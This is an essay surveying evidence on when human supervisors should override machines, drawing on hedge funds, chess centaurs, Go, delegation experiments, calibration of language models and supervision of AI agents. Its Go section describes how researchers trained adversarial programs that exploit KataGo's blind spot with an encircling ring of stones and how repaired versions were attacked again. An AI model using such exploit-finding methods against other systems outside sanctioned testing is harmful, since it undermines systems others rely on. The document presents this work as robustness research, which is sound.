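Hedge funds offer a broader but cruder comparison. In *Man vs. machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared discretionary funds, whose managers choose the investments, with systematic funds, which follow rules with little or no daily human intervention. The two types performed similarly from 1996 to 2014 after adjustment for risk, so the researchers found no basis for some large investors' decision to avoid systematic funds.

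An earlier draft covered 9,137 funds. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, gives its figures for average annual return after fees, over and above what common market risks would explain:

| Type of fund | Systematic | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (trades on economic trends) | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Equity | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Neither row shows a benefit from discretion, but the comparison is weak evidence about overrides. People design the rules of a systematic fund and decide when to change them, and many discretionary managers use models. Investors and managers also chose which type of fund to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Harvey has advised Man Group, an investment company that sells systematic funds, since 2005. The data end in 2014, so they can't be used to compare discretionary managers with funds that use current AI.

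### Noisy feedback and a view of risk

The averages do not rule out a few investors with excellent intuition, but such investors are hard to identify, even for themselves. Suppose a manager's overrides are right 55 per cent of the time, which would be valuable, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. After 400 overrides, luck typically moves the success rate by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the manager's five-point advantage would just begin to stand out. At one override a month, reaching 400 takes 33 years, and the market may have changed several times by then.

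Markets therefore fall short of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, which are regular patterns and good feedback. A profitable override may have been lucky, and the managers who sold on 9 August 2007 could reasonably argue that their decision was sensible even though it lost money. Judgment is easier to learn in trade credit, because a company with 7,000 customers finds out within weeks which of them paid.

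A better defence of human discretion in markets than forecasting skill is that people can contribute information the model lacks, as the lenders did with obscure private firms, and can decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a matter of preference. Khandani and Lo illustrate the role of preference with two gambles. One pays $75,000 or $25,000 with equal probability. The other pays $100,000 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1 million otherwise. The second has the higher expected value, $78,000 against $50,000, but someone who took it 35 times would have about an even chance of losing $1 million at least once. Only the owner of the money can say whether such a loss would be bearable, even if a model calculates these figures.

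AQR advises making that decision early, by keeping each investment small enough to hold through its worst periods. A manager who does this does not need to diagnose the cause of a crash within three days. With larger investments, the manager may have to sell even if the diagnosis is right.

People can also reconsider risk when results start to look strange. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) describes how Goldman's mortgage business lost small amounts on ten consecutive days in late 2006. About 15 managers and traders then spent three hours reviewing every position, the output of the risk models, and how the market "felt". They drew partly on intuition, but a routine comparison of actual profits with those the models predicted had prompted the meeting. The same check did not protect the bank's equity funds eight months later. In a report quoted by Khandani and Lo, Goldman's asset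 managers wrote that there had been no obvious early warning signs.

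## Human and machine partners in chess and Go

Chess and Go players get a result at the end of every game, whereas a fund manager may need decades to find out whether their overrides are better than guesses. The players have also worked for about twenty years with software that plays better than they do. In chess, teams of people and computers did better than either alone for a while, but the advantage faded as the software improved. In Go, an amateur beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid.

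### What games can test

According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), studying human error requires many recorded decisions, problems that are hard even for experts, and a way to compute the right answer. Chess endgames with six pieces or fewer meet all three requirements, and computers have solved every such position. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Anderson and colleagues examined 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments, and found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's skill or the time left.

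When more pieces are on the board, researchers usually measure errors with an engine, a program that plays chess. They compare its evaluation of the player's move with its evaluation of the best move it found. This is only an estimate, since an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result.

Chess and Go leave out much of the uncertainty that supervisors face elsewhere. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules are fixed, whereas the funds of August 2007 had to ask whether their market had changed. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from limits on how far ahead players can calculate. The games can therefore test whether a person finds errors in a machine's judgement of a familiar kind of problem, but they are a poor test of whether the person would notice a broken data feed or a new kind of problem.

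### Advanced chess

In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess" and hoped it would produce the best chess ever played. The computers checked each move for tactical mistakes, so the players could spend more time on strategy. The players also had a database of several million games. But they had little time to consult the computer or the database, and Kasparov wrote in 2010 that the games were far from perfect.

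A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The match in León ended 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the computer cancelling out his advantage in calculation. The Independent, which called the match an "utterly futile exercise", reported that he then won a five-minute playoff in which neither man had time to use his laptop.

The match suggests that a computer helps the weaker calculator more, though six games is a small sample. It could not show complementarity, where human and machine together do better than either alone, because neither player faced a computer playing by itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) finds that this distinction still needs attention in chess research. A study may show that people play better with an engine's help, but the engine might have played even better alone.

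### Two amateurs and three computers

The website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in 2005 that was open to people, computers and mixed teams. Players call a mixed team a centaur. The person in a centaur chooses every move, and so is in the loop.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament as "ZackS". In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Cramton's American rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player facing a gap that size would score roughly one point in every 300 games.

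The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on agreement between the engines. They divided the candidates between them and explored different lines separately. When one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

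Cramton and Stephen used a practical form of metacognition. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, so they could judge how much weight to give it. They also tried to compensate for the horizon effect, in which an engine misses a consequence just beyond its search depth. Comparing engines does not fully solve this problem, since the pair thought most engines had it. Following a line further by hand was a more independent check.

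They managed their time partly through preparation. Each team had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. In the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online games between engines, and on move 16 they played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. By then they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. They later used the extra time to find out which plans worked in the position.

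On move 23 of that game they overrode the engines. Nearly all of the engines' analysis favoured a quiet pawn move, but the pair moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won the game, but that doesn't prove the queen move was better, since the pawn move might have won too.

The method worked less well when a position was too complicated to analyse in time. Against an opponent called Rentner2, they spent a long time on one possible sacrifice, reached no clear conclusion, and were soon close to losing. In the next game they argued over a decision and lost most of their advantage.

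### How much one tournament proves

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team could also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The result is at least a counterexample to the idea that the best player with the best computer must win.

The result is weaker evidence about why the amateurs won. A four-game final leaves plenty of room for luck. If two equally strong teams draw half their games, each has about a 36 per cent chance of being ahead after four. ZackS also had to get through a qualifier and the earlier rounds, which makes pure luck less likely, but some team had to win, and people would have looked for a lesson in whichever one did. Besides their process, the pair had thorough opening preparation and long experience with their particular engines. Nobody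 tested whether the same method improved other amateurs' play.

Later events provide some support for Kasparov. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that mixed teams consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008, although engines were already superhuman. They also cite Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who compared the same people's performance in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence. Playing chess well and working well with a chess engine therefore seem to be different skills. But everyone in the comparison played tournament chess, so it doesn't establish that chess knowledge is useless in a mixed team.

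### When people stopped adding points

When researchers looked more closely at the moves, the human contribution appeared smaller. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study from about 2013, used the engine Stockfish 4 to grade 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and a nearly equal number by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move Stockfish rated best. However, the average error of freestyle teams as a whole was slightly larger than that of the computers.

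Average error is the more useful measure here, because a team can match an engine's top-ranked move most of the time and still lose through one bad choice. But the comparison was not entirely fair to the teams. The computers with the smallest errors played in matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, more than the freestyle teams had. Stockfish also spent less time on each move than the players had, so it may have marked some good moves as errors.

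A mixed team could still win a major event in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament that year in which 30 invited players met each other once and could use any software and hardware. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams and a team of helpers won by a single point. Williams had been winning such tournaments since 2007. Repeated wins over seven years are better evidence of skill than one surprise win, although part of that skill may lie in choosing hardware and preparing openings before the game.

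By 2017 the advantage of human-engine teams, or centaurs, was hard to see. With most of that year's Ultimate Challenge played, a player called Zor led with 7.5 points from 12 games, according to a participant's table in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Steamhammer and Ozymandias). The runner-up, half a point behind, had a label that apparently meant centaur. Zor had no such label and was probably an engine playing alone, but the table came with a warning that the labels might be wrong.

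People also lost points for their teams without overruling the engine. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* describes six such freestyle games. In three, a player entered the wrong move. In another, a player who was short of time and thought they had blundered resigned a playable position. In the fifth, a player left the game, and only in the sixth was an engine bug at fault.

Most top-level games of correspondence chess are now draws, even though the format might seem to give people the best chance to contribute, since they have days for each move and the main federation does not forbid engines. Zor had already drawn 75 per cent of its games in 2017, at a much faster pace. Draws alone do not show that the people are useless, because each side has a person and an engine, and equally valuable contributions from the two people would cancel out.

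A high draw rate makes any remaining human contribution very hard to measure. If 95 per cent of games are draws and a skilled person wins three of every five decisive games, that person scores 50.5 points in 100 games, where an evenly matched player would score 50. It would take about 2,000 games to distinguish such a small advantage clearly from luck, and a correspondence game can last a year or more.

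On this evidence, the visible human advantage ended between 2008 and 2017, probably late in that period. It is less clear when overriding the engine began to lose points on average, because none of these results comes from a record of individual overrides. The override rule suggests that this happened gradually, and that players' weaker doubts stopped being worth acting on before their stronger ones did. Old game records could provide a better answer if they included the engine's recommendation at each move, because a much stronger modern engine could then compare it with the move played.

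### A manager for two engines

Shoresh and Loewenstein separated choosing which partner to trust from finding a good move. They simulated a centaur, or human-machine team, with two chess programs. Maia learned from human games and imitates a strong amateur, while Leela learned only by playing against itself. The team plays any move the two programs agree on, and when they disagree, a "manager" picks one of the two moves.

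The first team had partners of similar strength, and its opponent was a version of Stockfish. Each manager played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who chose when the partners disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela playing alone) | 0.35 |
| Nobody (Maia playing alone) | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine searching one move deep | 0.48 |
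| The same engine at its most successful depth | 0.50 |
| A network trained to pick the better partner | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that simulated how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The oracle could run copies of both partners and the opponent, so it is not a realistic manager, but it shows how much a team could gain if its manager always knew which partner to trust. The expert engine captured about a quarter of that gain and the trained network a little over a third. Picking a partner at random gave a result between those of the two partners, so diversity did not help without a good manager.

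It is surprising that the expert engine did not do better, because at its greatest depth it would have scored 0.94 if it had chosen every move itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest the "curse of knowledge" as an explanation. The engine evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, but the weaker partners had to play it, so a brilliant move was a bad choice if they could not follow it up.

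The trained network received only the position as input, not the two proposed moves. It learned from the results of games in which the team had followed one partner or the other. Tests indicated that it had learned something about chess, such as which pieces were under attack, but gave no evidence that it was predicting the partners' moves. It had apparently learned in which positions each partner tended to do well.

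A human supervisor would find this hard to copy. In a 1982 experiment, machines did better on tactical problems and people on positional ones, which gives a simple rule for dividing the work. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no such rule for Maia and Leela. Features such as the number of pieces or the king's freedom had little effect individually, and a manager that added them up with fixed weights always chose the same partner.

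The task also gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose one partner is right in 90 per cent of disagreements. A manager who identifies the better move 80 per cent of the time, whoever proposed it, would do worse than always following that partner. If the partners were equals, the same manager would raise the share of disagreements resolved correctly from 50 to 80 per cent. A manager is useful only if they are right more often than the stronger partner when the partners disagree.

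In the experiments with unequal teams, both the expert engine and the trained network still improved on Leela alone when Leela was somewhat stronger than Maia, but neither did with two even stronger versions of Leela. The oracle still achieved large gains while rarely choosing Maia. The weaker partner could therefore still improve the team's play, but only in a few important decisions that neither realistic manager could identify.

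The simulation involved no people, and its trained manager had learned about only one pair of partners and one opponent. A human centaur can also do more than pick between two moves. Cramton and Stephen could explore a line, ask another engine, or propose their own move. The simulation is therefore best read as evidence of how hard it is to know whom to trust, and a real team might find ways around some of that difficulty.

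### KataGo's blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

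The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas in ordinary self-play a program learns from both sides of its games. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness after using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker places a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding them with a ring of its own stones, and then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger in time and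 loses the whole ring.

This attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, in which KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of the time. Yet the attacker ranked at about the level of a novice on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, a beginner at Go.

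KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually fell too late for a supervisor relying on it to intervene. The estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of each lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In a sample of 25 such games, KataGo's last chance to avoid losing came on average about six moves before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

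### New attacks on the repaired program

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding positions with encircled groups to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against a repaired version of KataGo from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and tested two others. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each defended program when the program used about 65,000 visits per move.

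| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on encircled positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used a variation of the same encirclement. To a human player, the variations look similar and are about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned from one did not reliably carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the attacker then revives one of its own dead groups. This attack won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though at a much lower search setting.

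The defences did make attacks require more computation, and both kinds of extra training worked well against the attacks they had included. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually succeed. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so these figures do not show how vulnerable the 2025 and 2026 versions are.

### From attacking to supervising

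Pelrine's wins show that a person can recognise a serious error by a system that plays far better overall, as long as the person understands the kind of position in which it fails. Many amateurs can see that a ring of stones is in danger. Go also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning such a skill, because the weakness follows a regular pattern and each game provides quick feedback.

But Pelrine was playing against KataGo, not supervising it. He knew about the flaw in advance and could steer every game towards it. A supervisor has to notice a flaw when it happens to arise, perhaps after hundreds of games in which the machine was right. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before a computer found it.

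A supervisor who knew about the flaw could have had time to act. In one of Pelrine's games, KataGo was forming a ring of stones by move 95, Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned on move 210. A supervisor with a specific rule, such as checking any ring of stones that the opponent is surrounding, could override KataGo only in those positions. Overriding every odd-looking move would make KataGo much weaker, because a superhuman player's best moves often look odd to an amateur.

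Training an attacker could therefore help identify flaws that supervisors should watch for. The list would be incomplete, as the two-stone trick showed, and supervisors would still need practice spotting these flaws in games where nobody was trying to cause them.

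## Experiments on whether people know when to step in

Kellin Pelrine could beat a Go program because he knew its flaw in advance. Most supervisors lack this knowledge and must judge, case by case, whether they or the machine are more likely to be right. Researchers can test this judgement with tasks that have known answers. In these experiments, people often step in on the wrong cases, apparently more because they misjudge their own ability than because they distrust the machine.

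### Who should hand work to whom

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, let people and an AI pass picture-sorting tasks to each other. Teams beat the AI alone only when the AI passed tasks to people. According to the study's manuscript, the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects into ten categories and earned five cents per correct answer.

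| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who could pass pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which could pass pictures to people | 87.0% |

The AI estimated the chance that each of its answers was right, and handed the picture to a person when that estimate was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone. This worked because the AI's estimates were low for many of the pictures it got wrong, and people could identify many of those. If every picture had gone to whichever partner was right, accuracy would have reached 89.9 per cent, so the rule achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain.

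The researchers worked out which pictures the AI would have handed off only afterwards, using answers from 146 people who had sorted all 100 pictures. These people did not know which pictures the AI would have passed to them. In a real workplace, people might take more care over such pictures, or tire of seeing only hard ones.

When people chose which pictures to hand over, they gained only about two points over working alone, which could have been chance. They sensibly kept more of the very easy pictures. But among pictures that fewer than 70 per cent of people could identify, they were no more likely to hand over the harder ones.

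An AI that refers cases to people only when it is unsure will not refer the errors it makes confidently. KataGo usually stayed confident until just before it lost to the attacker, so a rule based on its confidence would have sent those positions to a person too late. Referral worked better for the picture-sorting AI on one kind of unfamiliar input. When the researchers reduced the pictures' resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, but passing doubtful pictures to people raised the team's accuracy to about 63 per cent.

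### Poor self-knowledge or reluctance

People might hand the wrong pictures to the AI because they dislike using it, because they don't know a good rule, or because they can't tell which pictures they will get wrong. Fügener and colleagues tested these explanations on another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. The suggested rule was to keep a picture only when their certainty was 4.

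| Group | Pictures passed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Told the rule | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule passed more than twice as many pictures to the AI, so they were not strongly opposed to using it. Even applying the rule automatically raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, to roughly the level of the AI alone. Something else must therefore explain most of the gap between this result and the 87 per cent that the AI achieved by passing pictures to people.

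Fügener and colleagues blame poor self-knowledge. People's certainty was informative, since those who were free to choose correctly identified 43 per cent of the pictures they kept when their certainty rating was lowest and 87 per cent when it was highest. But among hard pictures, average certainty hardly changed as difficulty increased. Someone who mistakes one breed of dog for another may feel as sure as someone who knows the breed. People may also still have been reluctant to hand pictures to the AI. Those whose low ratings automatically sent pictures to it seem to have given higher ratings, perhaps to keep the pictures.

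In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own information than because they underestimated the AI. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the others to people along with the AI's prediction.

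### When the team does worse than its better member

People can do better with an AI's help than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the typical spread of the results. This gives an effect size, which is positive when the team did better.

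| Team compared with | Experiments | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI | Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of people or AI | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of people or AI | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, the teams did not achieve complementarity. Their results varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any particular team.

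In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. The gain for creation is based on only 34 of the 370 results and is not clearly different from zero, though it is clearly different from the loss for decisions.

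The reversal when people outperformed the AI is more relevant to supervisors. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People working alone were 81 per cent accurate at identifying birds, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 90 per cent for the team. People working alone were 55 per cent accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 69 per cent for the team. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. The simulated chess managers also had trouble choosing the right partner to rely on.

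In more than 95 per cent of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these people were in the loop. Someone on the loop makes fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to make a good one worse but also gets less practice. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

### What newer studies change

AI has improved greatly since June 2023, so it now outperforms people on many more tasks. If the earlier pattern still holds, people who choose freely between their own answer and the AI's will lower the team's accuracy more often than they did in these experiments. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier face-matching studies, and the results fit this expectation because people with AI help did not beat the AI alone in any of them.

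Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

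Teams with feedback had an average effect size of +0.12, against −0.17 for those without. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people can find out that it was wrong. The evidence for a benefit is tentative, because none of these studies assigned feedback at random and the uncertainty ranges for both positive figures include zero.

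In a later experiment with about 290 people, Fügener and colleagues did assign feedback at random. After each picture, half of the people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. Their accuracy was 54.4 per cent, against 53.4 per cent for the others, and both groups passed pictures on to the AI about equally often. The AI gave no explanations, so this result is compatible with Berger and colleagues' analysis, in which feedback without explanations also made no clear difference.

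People can also learn the wrong lesson from late feedback. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed 26 people playing a naval game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. After bad games, many launched their attacks later, although the timing of their defence had more effect on the score. The sample is small, and the researchers inferred the players' reasoning from their moves. But a supervisor who sees only the final result of a long series of decisions has the same difficulty working out which ones affected it.

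When a formula combines independent judgements, the person doesn't have to decide whom to trust. Berger and colleagues note that gains from this method are well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors. Like the share analysts' forecasts, this is not evidence that people know when to override.

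### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A supervisor could better choose which cases to check if the machine had good metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that its confidence was reliably lower when it was wrong. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a machine is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who is 100 per cent confident in every right answer and 99 per cent confident in every wrong one. This person is badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could spot all the errors.

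Good sensitivity can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right in 60 per cent of cases of every kind and can consult one of two advisers on 100 cases.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 70 | 60 |
| Confident answers | 100, of which 70 are right | 50, of which 45 are right |
| Doubtful answers | None | 50, of which 15 are right |
| Best way to use the adviser | Always follow | Follow only confident answers |
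| Right answers for the team | 70 | 45 + 30 = 75 |

The 30 in the last row comes from the person deciding B's 50 doubtful cases alone, with 60 per cent accuracy. In general:

team accuracy = share of cases where the adviser is confident and right + share where the adviser is doubtful × the person's accuracy on those cases

B's advantage disappears if the person is right on only half of the doubtful cases, which is quite possible if the person and the system find the same cases hard.

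Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a more general version, in which the person switches to the AI's answer once it is at least as likely to be right as their own. They then tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one. On average they were right 55 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's answer. The middle column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent means the confidence is useless.

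| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

People did far better with the AI in the last row than with the one in the first, even though it was much less accurate. For the fourth row, the simplest version of Li and Steyvers' formula predicts about 82 per cent, so participants did not use the confidence ratings perfectly. The researchers had set the sensitivity of the two most sensitive AIs at 99 per cent, which is close to ideal.

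Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an AI should report its record of sensitivity as well as its confidence in each answer. They suggest a thermometer-like display and five to ten minutes of training, but test neither. People have no good reason to follow confidence ratings of unknown quality, which could help explain why showing the AI's confidence made no clear difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis.

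Servajean and Servajean measured how informative confidence ratings were in three language models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged, for example, whether a sentence was positive or negative, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence tends to look more informative on easier tasks, so the researchers adjusted for how well each model did the task. On the adjusted scale, 0 means that confidence carries no information and 1 means that it uses all the information behind the answer. The models scored between about 0.65 and 0.90, so their confidence was useful but imperfect, at least on short questions with two possible answers. Newer models may do better, and the scores do not show how well an AI agent can judge its progress through a day's work.

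As the override rule recommends, the models also usually became more cautious about giving an answer when the prompt described wrongly giving that answer as high-risk.

People's own sensitivity can be very low. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), participants scored 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance, on an unadjusted scale where 0 means no information. Their confidence was only slightly informative, so a supervisor with this little insight would need a second source of evidence before overriding an automated decision.

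### How many systems one person can run

Good judgement is of little use to a supervisor who has too many systems to watch. Engineers estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out, the number of systems one person can run. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must spend on it before leaving it alone again:

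fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise 5/1 + 1, or six, drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator spends a minute on each of the other five, then returns to the first.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no free time and assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If the operator needs an extra minute to remember what each drone was doing, the interaction time becomes two minutes and the limit falls to 3.5, or three whole drones. If all six lose their satellite signal at once, the last drone waits five minutes before the operator looks at it, which is too late if its intervention window is shorter.

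Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many missiles in flight one person can supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent new targets while also handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where studies had found a similar decline when controllers handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

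They also proposed a more general warning sign, a drop in performance once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up one minute in six, so six drones would keep the operator busy all the time, five for 83 per cent of it and four for 67 per cent. A sensible limit would therefore be four drones, even though the fan-out formula gives six. The Navy's missiles needed little attention, so the experiment does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 machines that need more.

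### The Air Force's planning experiments

Battle planning involves fewer decisions, but AI can now produce options faster than people can read them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to find out how software could help the crews who direct aircraft and weapons. That September, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that in one comparison people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans were workable.

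The Air Force reported better results from the third DASH experiment. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were usable. The software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were usable. These figures compare the best software with people in general, so they overstate the advantage of a typical system. Even so, the gap in usable options is large, which removes one obvious reason to prefer the human plans.

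The comparison measures who plans better and does not test whether people can supervise the planning. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the people in Claude's example needed to write three of their own. If 97 per cent of plans are usable and errors are independent, a set of ten would contain at least one unusable plan about 26 per cent of the time. An officer who needs only one good plan could check one or two and ignore the rest. The important figure is then how often officers approve an unusable plan, which the published comparisons of speed and quality do not include.

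### How experienced users supervise AI agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses records of everyday use to show how people's supervision changes with practice. It covers users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, who can approve each action or let the agent act without asking. New users let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions.

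The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, checking fewer actions beforehand and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is evidence against the idea that people who stop approving each action have stopped paying attention.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean better ones. Nobody can tell how many interruptions prevented a mistake without knowing what the agent would have done next. A user who lets the agent run for longer may also have more to correct in each turn. And people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten, so some of the change may not come from experience. The agent also helped find doubtful cases. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more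 than twice as often as people interrupted it.

### From short tasks to rare emergencies

Using students or online workers as participants may matter less than one would expect. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis included doctors, students and online workers, and found no clear difference in how well teams did by type of participant. Fügener and colleagues also cite research in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own abilities. An experienced supervisor may therefore perform the task much better than a student but be only slightly better at knowing when they are wrong.

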